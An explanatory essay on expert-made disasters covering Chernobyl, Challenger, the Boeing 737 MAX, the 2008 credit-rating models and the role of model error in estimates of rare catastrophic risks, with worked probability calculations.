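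The designers also had an interest in how the accident was explained. In 1990 the institute that designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone could not have caused the damage. The commission rejected this conclusion because the institute could not vouch for the accuracy of its methods.

Some later accounts still emphasize the operators' actions. The American Nuclear Society's *Chernobyl Through the Mist of Decades* stresses that they bypassed safety systems that would have interrupted the test, and that they pressed the shutdown button about 30 seconds later than planned. But the control rods were already out of the core when the test began, so pressing the button on time might have changed little.

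### Estimates of the deaths

The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* reports that the explosion killed two workers and that radiation sickness killed 28 people within weeks. It also cites a United Nations committee's figures of about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal, and the committee's conclusion that no evidence shows any other major effect of the radiation on public health.

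Much higher death tolls are mostly predictions. In 2005 a group of UN agencies called the Chernobyl Forum estimated that up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. A 2006 study led by Elisabeth Cardis estimated that radiation from the accident would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths in Europe by 2065, with a plausible range from 6,700 to 38,000.

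The two differ largely because the second includes hundreds of millions of people who received tiny doses. Suppose that 500 million people each receive an extra 0.5 millisieverts, about a fifth of what people get from natural sources in a year. A common assumption is that the risk of fatal cancer is 5 percent per sievert, in proportion to the dose however small. The expected number of deaths is then:

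- 500,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.05 = 12,500

Roughly 100 million of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect the increase. The committee's failure to find thousands of extra deaths therefore does not rule out the prediction, but nobody knows whether the assumption holds at such low doses.

The biologist Alexey Yablokov and colleagues claim in a book that the accident had caused nearly a million deaths by 2004. They attribute differences in death rates between more and less contaminated areas to radiation without properly allowing for other causes, so their estimate deserves much less weight.

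Chernobyl counts as an expert-made catastrophe because of the lasting damage to the region. The contamination had forced 135,000 people from their homes by August 1986, and much of the land around the plant is still off limits. The confirmed deaths alone would not be enough to include it.

### Foresight, communication and motivation

The flaws in the original design were mainly a failure of foresight. The designers' calculations were wrong, and until shortly before the accident Soviet computers could not run the three-dimensional models the reactor needed. This excuse is weaker for the years after 1973, because the measurements moved further from the predictions and nobody properly investigated why.

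The failure in the control room was one of communication. The operators were partly to blame, because they knew that they were breaking the 15-rod limit at least some of the time. But they thought they were risking an uneven spread of power, not an explosion, and they trusted the shutdown button to stop the reactor safely.

The designers and their ministry are harder to classify after 1983. They knew of the flaw and had remedies for it, because they announced the main ones within six weeks of the accident, including more absorbers in the core, a minimum margin of 30 rods and a stop to prevent the main rods from rising all the way. Yet the commission suspected that the designers had never worked out how bad the consequences could be, and INSAG reports a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Because the designers knew of the flaw, it would be misleading to call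 Chernobyl simply a "normal accident", one that arises from failures interacting in ways nobody foresaw.

If that belief was sincere, the designers still lacked foresight in 1986. But the Kurchatov Institute had asked for the analysis that could have corrected them, and more than two years later it still had not been done. The commission found that the industry routinely put output and cost ahead of safety, so this neglect looks more like a failure of motivation than an honest mistake.

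## Gradual acceptance of risk: Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX

NASA's engineers and managers openly discussed the flaw that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, unlike the designers of the Chernobyl reactor, who had known about its flaw for years without telling the operators. NASA recorded the shuttle's flaw at one flight review after another and approved the flights anyway. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*, meaning that people gradually come to accept a warning sign as normal because no disaster has followed it yet.

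### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all. In outline, Vaughan's account has four steps:

1. *An anomaly appears.* After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eaten about a twentieth of an inch into one ring.
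2. *The people responsible judge it acceptable.* Tests suggested that a ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal, and each joint had a second ring as a backup.
3. *It recurs without disaster.* Damage became common from 1984 onward, but every shuttle came home.
4. *It becomes the new standard.* Reviewers now asked whether the latest damage was worse than the damage they had already accepted, not why the rings were eroding.

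NASA came to accept the risk without anyone having to break a rule. After a shuttle flight in April 1985, engineers found that one main O-ring had failed to seal and that gas had begun to erode its backup. NASA formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction six times in a row.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's 1986 report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman criticized the reasoning behind the second step. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of its full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three." Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The erosion also varied from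 flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so it could easily be three times as deep on the next flight. NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but some of the measurements used to build it were double what its curve predicted.

Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. NASA originally approved the engines for a given running time only after two sample engines had run twice that long without failure. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades, NASA instead set the limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, the earliest point at which it had found cracks. It also stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke completely. Feynman said this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly, but NASA had little evidence that they did.

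### The teleconference before launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was below freezing. Cold makes rubber rings stiff and slow to spring back into a gap. In a teleconference, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. After that launch, the engineers had found some of the worst leakage past the rings.

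One NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. They had some reason for doubt, since gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F and the engineers could not say at what temperature a joint would fail. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. The engineers still objected, but a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol's managers approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight.

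The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The discussion of temperature that night covered only flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. The commission later added the undamaged flights. Rings had suffered damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was:

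- (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003, or about 1 in 300

The calculation is simple, though it is easier to think of once you know that cold was to blame.

### Two estimates of the risk

Feynman reports that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at about 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

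The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate for a mature design somewhat below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." They were treating the need for a safe shuttle as evidence that it was safe.

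However, the engineers disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100.

Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record was very weak evidence for management's figure. The chance of 24 safe flights is:

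- at a risk of 1 in 100,000: 0.99999²⁴ ≈ 0.9998
- at a risk of 1 in 100: 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely should have ended up only 56 percent confident in management's, before considering the damaged rings. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two were lost, or about one in 68. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of two losses would have been about one in a million.

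The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 is also some of the best evidence for Vaughan's theory, because she had published her book seven years earlier and could not have fitted the theory to that accident. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

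### Four mechanisms

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, draw on Vaughan and later writers to list four mechanisms behind this kind of drift:

- *Production pressure*: schedules and competition make safety checks look like obstacles, until the people urging caution have to prove that there is a danger.
- *False assurance from past success*: people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
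- *Structural secrecy*: the division of labor and layers of management keep information from those who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything.
- *Erosion of independent oversight*: a regulator and the industry it regulates grow so cooperative that the regulator stops checking for itself.

The first three are easy to see in Challenger. Thiokol's engineers had to show that the launch would fail, much as critics of leaded gasoline had to prove harm under Kehoe's rule. Earlier flights counted as evidence that the next one would be safe. The managers on the call did not tell the officials in charge of the launch that Thiokol had objected, apparently because they considered the matter settled.

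These mechanisms don't require anyone to knowingly trade lives for money, as the main rival explanation does. Barkett and colleagues apply them to AI companies and to the Boeing 737 MAX. The 737 MAX is a better test than Challenger because Vaughan developed her theory from Challenger. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in disaster.

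### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, promising up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing had been planning a new aircraft. But in the spring of 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Within months Boeing decided instead to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an analyst's estimate that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

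Airlines would also save money if their 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. Boeing made this a design objective. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

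The new engines were too big to hang in the old position, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher. This changed how the plane handled with its nose pitched up steeply. In one test maneuver the FAA requires, the control column's resistance to the pilot decreased as the turn tightened, when it should have changed smoothly. Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

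A sensor on each side of the nose measured the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots.

### More power from a single sensor

At first MCAS was meant only for rare, high-speed maneuvers. It activated only when it received signals of both a high angle of attack and a strong g-force. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests then showed that the plane also handled poorly at low speed near a stall, where the wings lose lift. In March 2016 the program's leaders approved a version that worked at low speed. This version no longer needed the g-force signal and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still showed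 a high angle, MCAS activated again a few seconds later.

The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could cause it to push the nose down repeatedly, about four times as strongly as in the original design. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after making this change.

Employees had noticed both problems. In December 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could set off MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight, another asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague said he didn't think so, except that a pilot countering MCAS could end up with the stabilizer far out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that when he approved the redesign, he had not known that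 MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

Past success was also misleading in the case of the 737 MAX. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing pointed regulators to a similar system on a military tanker, the KC-46, as sufficient evidence that MCAS was safe. But the tanker's system compared two sensors, while the 737 MAX's relied on one.

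The MAX fits Vaughan's four steps less closely than Challenger does, because airlines did not see years of harmless MCAS failures before the first crash. The design changed gradually, as each modification started from a version that Boeing had already judged acceptable. Production pressure and structural secrecy explain more of this case than the normalization of a recurring anomaly does.

### Four seconds or ten

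Relying on one sensor was defensible only if pilots could quickly correct a false activation. Boeing assumed that they would react in about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic." Boeing repeated this finding in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the committee found no evidence that it did.

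One slow reaction does not show how common slow reactions are, and the same document gives about four seconds as typical. But even rare ones matter when the result is a crash. Regulators generally want a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose that a sensor fails once in a million hours. Then fewer than 1 in 1,000 crews can be allowed to react too slowly:

- 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

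Boeing's tests could not have justified that much confidence in pilots. Boeing also never tested how crews would cope with the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off at the same time.

Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a "new function" could mean more certification work and training. They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's leaders approved the more powerful version, its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed had not heard about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether Forkner had.

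That November, Forkner told a colleague in a message that he had unknowingly lied to regulators about MCAS. Two months later he asked the FAA to delete references to MCAS from another training document. If the message means what it appears to, he made that request knowing that what he had told regulators was false.

### Certification by Boeing's own employees

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work. Some Boeing employees, called *authorized representatives*, check designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. The arrangement is defensible because the manufacturer employs most of the people who understand the plane, and flying became much safer during decades of delegation.

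The weakness is that representatives may have to delay their employer's most important product. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure," and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test and did not report it to the FAA. Another had approved the plan to describe MCAS as part of Speed Trim.

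The FAA's own specialists could not always make up for this. FAA managers sided with Boeing against 13 technical experts, four other managers and a pilot in a separate dispute over how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris. The cables played no part in the crashes, but the dispute suggests that the problem went beyond MCAS.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, it pointed out that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA by name and called it new, which the committee accepts. According to an international panel of aviation authorities, Boeing gave the information in fragments to separate groups within the FAA, so it was hard for anyone there to see what the system could do. This explanation reconciles the two accounts. Such fragmentation is a clear example of structural secrecy, although the 2013 meeting suggests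 that some of the secrecy was deliberate.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is often prosecutorial. But its main facts come from Boeing's own emails and documents, so they are more reliable than its judgments about motive.

### The first crash and the FAA's estimate

On 28 October 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. The plane landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew flew the same plane. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

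In early November, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for handling a false sensor reading. Neither notice mentioned MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. In December the FAA estimated that, without a software change, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the change.

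The estimate sounds damning, but it covered decades of flying by a much larger fleet. Suppose that the fleet would eventually consist of 4,800 planes, each flying for 30 years. Fewer than 400 were in service at the time:

- one crash per (4,800 × 30) / 15 = 9,600 years of flying by one plane
- 350 planes × 5 months ≈ 146 years of flying, or a risk of about 1.5 percent

A risk of 1.5 percent is very high for a modern airliner, though it may have seemed tolerable while waiting for a repair. The estimate was also hard to reconcile with the crash that had prompted it. By October 2018 the whole fleet had accumulated only very roughly 150 years of flying. A simple projection from that record would have given about one more crash in the next five months. A single crash is poor evidence of a rate, but the FAA's figure could be right only if the first crash had been extremely bad luck or the instructions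 to pilots had removed nearly all the danger.

The second crash came on 10 March 2019. Shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa, a sensor failed, and MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight. The crew cut power to the stabilizer, as the notices advised, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn it by hand, and they switched the power back on. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. US investigators later argued that the Ethiopian report did not adequately cover the crew's handling of the plane, including its excessive speed. Even so, Boeing had designed a system whose safety depended on crews handling its failure correctly.

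China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. A draft FAA review from February had found that the certification of MCAS complied with the agency's rules. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, that review was the first time the FAA had done its own detailed analysis of MCAS.

### The legal outcome

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading, and pilots train in a simulator.

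In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company improved its compliance. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged Forkner separately. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

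In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight, and that May the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In 2025 the department instead offered not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families. Many families objected. O'Connor dismissed the case that November at the government's request, although he wrote that the agreement did not hold Boeing sufficiently accountable.

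## Shared errors in expert models: the 2008 financial crisis

Before 2008, most banks, rating agencies, investors and regulators in the market for mortgage securities relied, directly or indirectly, on the same kind of model, which underestimated how many borrowers might default at once. The market seemed much better protected against a single error than Boeing's MCAS, which was controlled by one sensor, because all of these groups had reason to check the risks.

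### Turning risky mortgages into AAA securities

Wall Street firms bought thousands of mortgages at a time, pooled them, and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. They divided the claims into layers called *tranches*. When borrowers default, the bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses nothing until the ones below it are worthless. Investors in the lower tranches receive more interest in return.

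*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the effect with two bonds, each of which has a 10 percent chance of default and otherwise pays $1. The junior tranche defaults if either bond does, and the senior tranche defaults only if both do. If the bonds default independently, the senior tranche has a 1 percent chance of default (0.1 × 0.1). With three bonds and three tranches, the risk to the top tranche falls to 0.1 percent. But if the bonds always default together, the senior tranche has the same 10 percent chance of default as each bond.

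A pool of mediocre loans can produce very safe securities, as long as the loans don't default together. The three main rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, gave the top tranches AAA, their highest grade. About 60 percent of structured finance products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds.

The lower tranches, often rated BBB, were harder to sell. Banks pooled these too and cut the new pool into tranches, creating a *collateralized debt obligation*, or CDO. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official American report on the crisis, reports that the rating agencies gave AAA to about 80 percent of the new tranches. The agencies believed that if one mortgage security went bad, the next had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time.

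### When borrowers default together

Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default. A loan that defaults repays nothing, and the lower tranches absorb the first 20 defaults. If the loans are independent, the chance of more than 20 defaults is about 2 in 100 million.

Now suppose that there is a 10 percent chance of a slump, in which each loan defaults with a probability of 30 percent. To keep the average at 5 percent, the probability in normal times must be about 2.2 percent:

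- average risk of a loan: 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.022 ≈ 0.05
- chance of more than 20 defaults: 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × (almost 0) ≈ 0.10

The average loan is no riskier than before, but the top tranche is almost five million times as likely to lose money. Experience would also be misleading, because nine times out of ten the pool would do better than its 5 percent average.

The rating agencies did not make the crude mistake of treating loans as independent. According to Coval and colleagues, all three offered software that used versions of the *Gaussian copula*, a method for linking the chances of separate events. In its simplest form, the model gives each loan a score:

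- score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

*M* represents the state of the economy and is the same for every loan, while *Z* represents the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A loan defaults if its score falls below a cutoff, which is −1.645 for a loan with a 5 percent chance of default. The correlation ρ (rho) determines how closely the scores move together. When ρ is 0, defaults are independent, and when it is 1, either all the loans default or none do.

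A single number thus stood for everything that might make borrowers default together. In a very large pool of loans with a 5 percent chance of default, it makes an enormous difference:

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that more than 20% of the loans default |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 43 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 17 |

No value of ρ raises this chance above about 8 percent, so the formula cannot reproduce the slump in the example above.

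The agencies also had little data to base it on. Lending to *subprime* borrowers, those with weak credit, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so most of the loans were too new to have much of a track record. House prices had been rising, and a borrower in trouble could usually sell the house or refinance. Defaults therefore looked rarer and less connected than they would in a slump.

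### Predicted and actual defaults

In March 2007, analysts at First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, asked Fitch what its model for subprime securities assumed. Fitch answered that house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. It said that if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for an extended period, the model would break down completely and the damage might reach the AAA tranches. National house prices later fell by more than a quarter.

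S&P estimated that a AAA-rated CDO had a 0.12 percent chance of defaulting within five years. By its own later count, about 28 percent of them defaulted, more than 200 times its estimate. The agencies later gave "junk" ratings, the range for speculative debt, to 27 of 30 AAA tranches from CDOs that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had sold in 2007.

AAA tranches cut directly from pools of mortgages held up much better. Coval and colleagues show why with a simulation of 40 pools, each containing 100 bonds with a 5 percent chance of default in five years. They cut each pool into three tranches, then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second pool and cut that into three. By the rating agencies' standards, both the top tranche of an original pool and the middle tranche of the second pool earned AAA.

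They then raised the bonds' chance of default. At 7.5 percent, the top tranche of an ordinary pool kept its AAA rating, while the second-round tranche dropped to the BBB range. At 10 percent, the second-round tranche lost half of its expected value. A CDO made from mortgage securities was a second-round security, so an error too small to matter for the original tranches could ruin it. The simulation also understated the risk to the second round, because it treated the 40 pools as unrelated, while the real pools all depended on American house prices.

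### Many checks with one flaw

Several groups could have caught the error, but each had a reason to leave the question to the rating agencies.

- *Bankers* designed CDOs to meet the agencies' requirements. Michael Lamont, who had helped run the CDO business at Deutsche Bank, told the Commission that it wasn't his job to decide whether the agencies' assumptions were right.
- *CDO managers* chose which securities to buy. One of them, Wing Chau, said that the stability of the ratings had lulled him and many investors into a sense of comfort.
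- *Regulators* let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against others of investment grade. When a model underestimated a risk, it also reduced the cushion against the resulting loss.

The market had once included more skeptical buyers. In the 1990s insurance companies bought many mortgage securities, and specialist bond insurers analyzed the loans before guaranteeing the securities. CDO managers later outbid traditional investors for the riskier tranches. Mark Adelson, an analyst at the time, told the Commission that the newcomers were "derivatives folks" rather than mortgage professionals.

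Most CDOs had ratings from at least two agencies, but the extra ratings offered less protection than they appeared to, because the agencies' errors were correlated, much as the borrowers' defaults were. Suppose each of three agencies has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. All three will miss it one time in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one time in 10 if they use the same method and the mistake comes from that method.

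Some of the firms that lost the most had created the CDOs and kept the supposedly safest tranches, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the Swiss bank UBS. According to CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011), the insurer AIG had sold $79 billion of protection on mortgage-backed securities. The US government had to rescue it. Banks stopped lending to one another because they did not know which banks were solvent. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the crisis turned into the worst worldwide recession since the 1930s.

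A few experts foresaw trouble. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned a conference of central bankers that pay in finance rewarded people for taking hidden risks of rare but severe losses, and that banks might stop trusting one another in a crisis. Several prominent economists in the audience dismissed his warning.

### Three reports on the causes

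The Commission published its findings in January 2011, in what the R Street Institute (2018) describes as three separate reports. The six Democratic appointees supported the main report, and the four Republican appointees dissented.

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission held that the crisis was avoidable. Its *Conclusions* blame failures of regulation and corporate governance, excessive borrowing, ill-prepared policy makers and widespread breaches of ethics. The majority particularly criticized the Federal Reserve for not using its power to set standards for mortgage lending, and called the rating agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction."

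Three dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, complained that the majority had listed everything that went wrong instead of explaining what caused the crisis, and they named ten essential causes. Courthouse News reports that they also pointed to Europe's credit bubble, which is a good reason to doubt that American regulation was the main cause. European banks relied on the same ratings and bought the same securities, but that hardly explains why house prices soared in Spain. The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, mainly blamed US housing policy for encouraging risky mortgages.

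The financial crisis commission's majority and its three dissenters both criticized the rating agencies, according to PBS's *Financial crisis commission strikes some common ground*. But the majority rejected the idea that "computer models gone haywire" caused the crisis, according to KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011). This is fair in that people chose the models and ignored warnings about them. The models still mattered, though, because the AAA ratings based on them persuaded cautious investors to buy and regulators to relax.

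Griffin and Tang's study of CDO ratings at one agency gives a better reason not to blame the models alone. They found that the agency often adjusted its model's results in the issuer's favor. If it had kept to its own model and standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average. The CDOs that received larger adjustments also performed worse later. The ratings were therefore even more optimistic than the model, which was already too optimistic about housing, though this doesn't settle how far the people involved believed the ratings.

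### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a more general problem with very low estimates of risk. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation itself is right. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, the full probability is:

- P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

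Here P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, which is the number experts report. The second half of the formula covers *model error*, a flaw in the theory or calculation behind that number.

Suppose that a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Then:

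- P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, or a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. With the same assumptions about flaws, the effect depends on how small the report's estimate is:

| Report's estimate | Full probability | Share due to model error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
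| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| Impossible | 1 in a million | 100% |

Lowering the total in the last two rows requires better evidence that the argument is sound, or a second argument that does not depend on it, rather than a more precise calculation.

The 0.12 percent estimate for AAA-rated CDOs was not especially tiny, but the chance of a flaw was much larger than 1 in 1,000. If an investor had allowed a 10 percent chance that the model was badly wrong about housing, and a 30 percent chance of default in that case, the result would have been:

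- 0.0012 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 ≈ 0.031

That is about 3 percent, or 26 times S&P's estimate. These inputs are easier to choose in hindsight, but even a 1 percent chance of a flaw would have more than tripled the risk.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of calculation, model and theory. The rating agencies made errors of the first two kinds. In May 2008 Moody's admitted that a programming bug had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities, and Fitch's model didn't account for falling house prices. As an example of an error of theory, Ord and colleagues cite the physicist Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin left out the heat that radioactivity produces inside the planet because nobody had discovered radioactivity yet.

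When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, the possibility of an unknown flaw in the estimate raises it on average, because the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. For an ordinary risk, a flaw could just as easily mean that the estimate is too high.

More seriously, P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is usually a guess. If it is also one in a billion, the flaw makes no difference. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to use in their main example, the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in New York put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below 2 in a billion a year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake.

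The collider's safety case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out an important flaw in this argument that experts had overlooked. People could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the experts' original conclusion still held.

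Independent arguments are the best remedy for shared errors. A 2008 study of whether CERN's Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes gave three such arguments that it could not. Several physical theories imply that the black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Even if both of these arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars showed that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Someone who doubts one argument can still rely on the others. A second credit rating from another agency gave much less protection because it came from a similar model.

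The legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind the black-hole study spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that as an overall estimate.

### Castle Bravo

Errors of this kind also occur in well-funded physics. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its designers at Los Alamos had expected 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*.

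The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, 40 percent of the total, to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as almost inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, which released more tritium and fed the fusion. The designers' model was wrong because it left out a reaction that existing theory allowed.

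Fallout from Castle Bravo spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The designers were among the best physicists in the world and knew the stakes were high. Still, the test is famous because the error was so large, so it isn't evidence of how often experts make errors like it.

### Overconfidence about physical constants

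Measurements of physical constants provide a better estimate of that frequency, because physicists publish a margin of error with each measurement and later measurements test that margin. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge gave the speed of light as 299,776 kilometers per second, with a margin of 4, but the true value is 16 higher.

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff studied the history of such measurements in 1986, and Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) summarize the result in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*. If the physicists' margins of error had been right, about 2 percent of new results would have differed from the old ones by more than 2.3 standard deviations, but about 10 to 40 percent did.

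*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), a much larger study, compared 41,000 measurements from physics, medicine and other fields. For a small set of fundamental constants, 7.8 percent of pairs of measurements disagreed by more than five times their combined uncertainty. If errors followed the usual bell curve, about 6 in 10 million would. Part of the excess came from the strength of gravity, which is notoriously hard to measure, but large disagreements were far more common than expected in every field. Bailey also found that physics measurements made at around the same time agreed better than those made further apart, which suggests that physicists shared methods or expectations, and therefore errors.

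These studies concern measurements rather than estimates of catastrophic risks, and a physicist who misjudges a constant usually harms nobody. But they show that even skilled, careful experts can give unreliable margins of error, especially for the extreme cases that matter most when estimating those risks.

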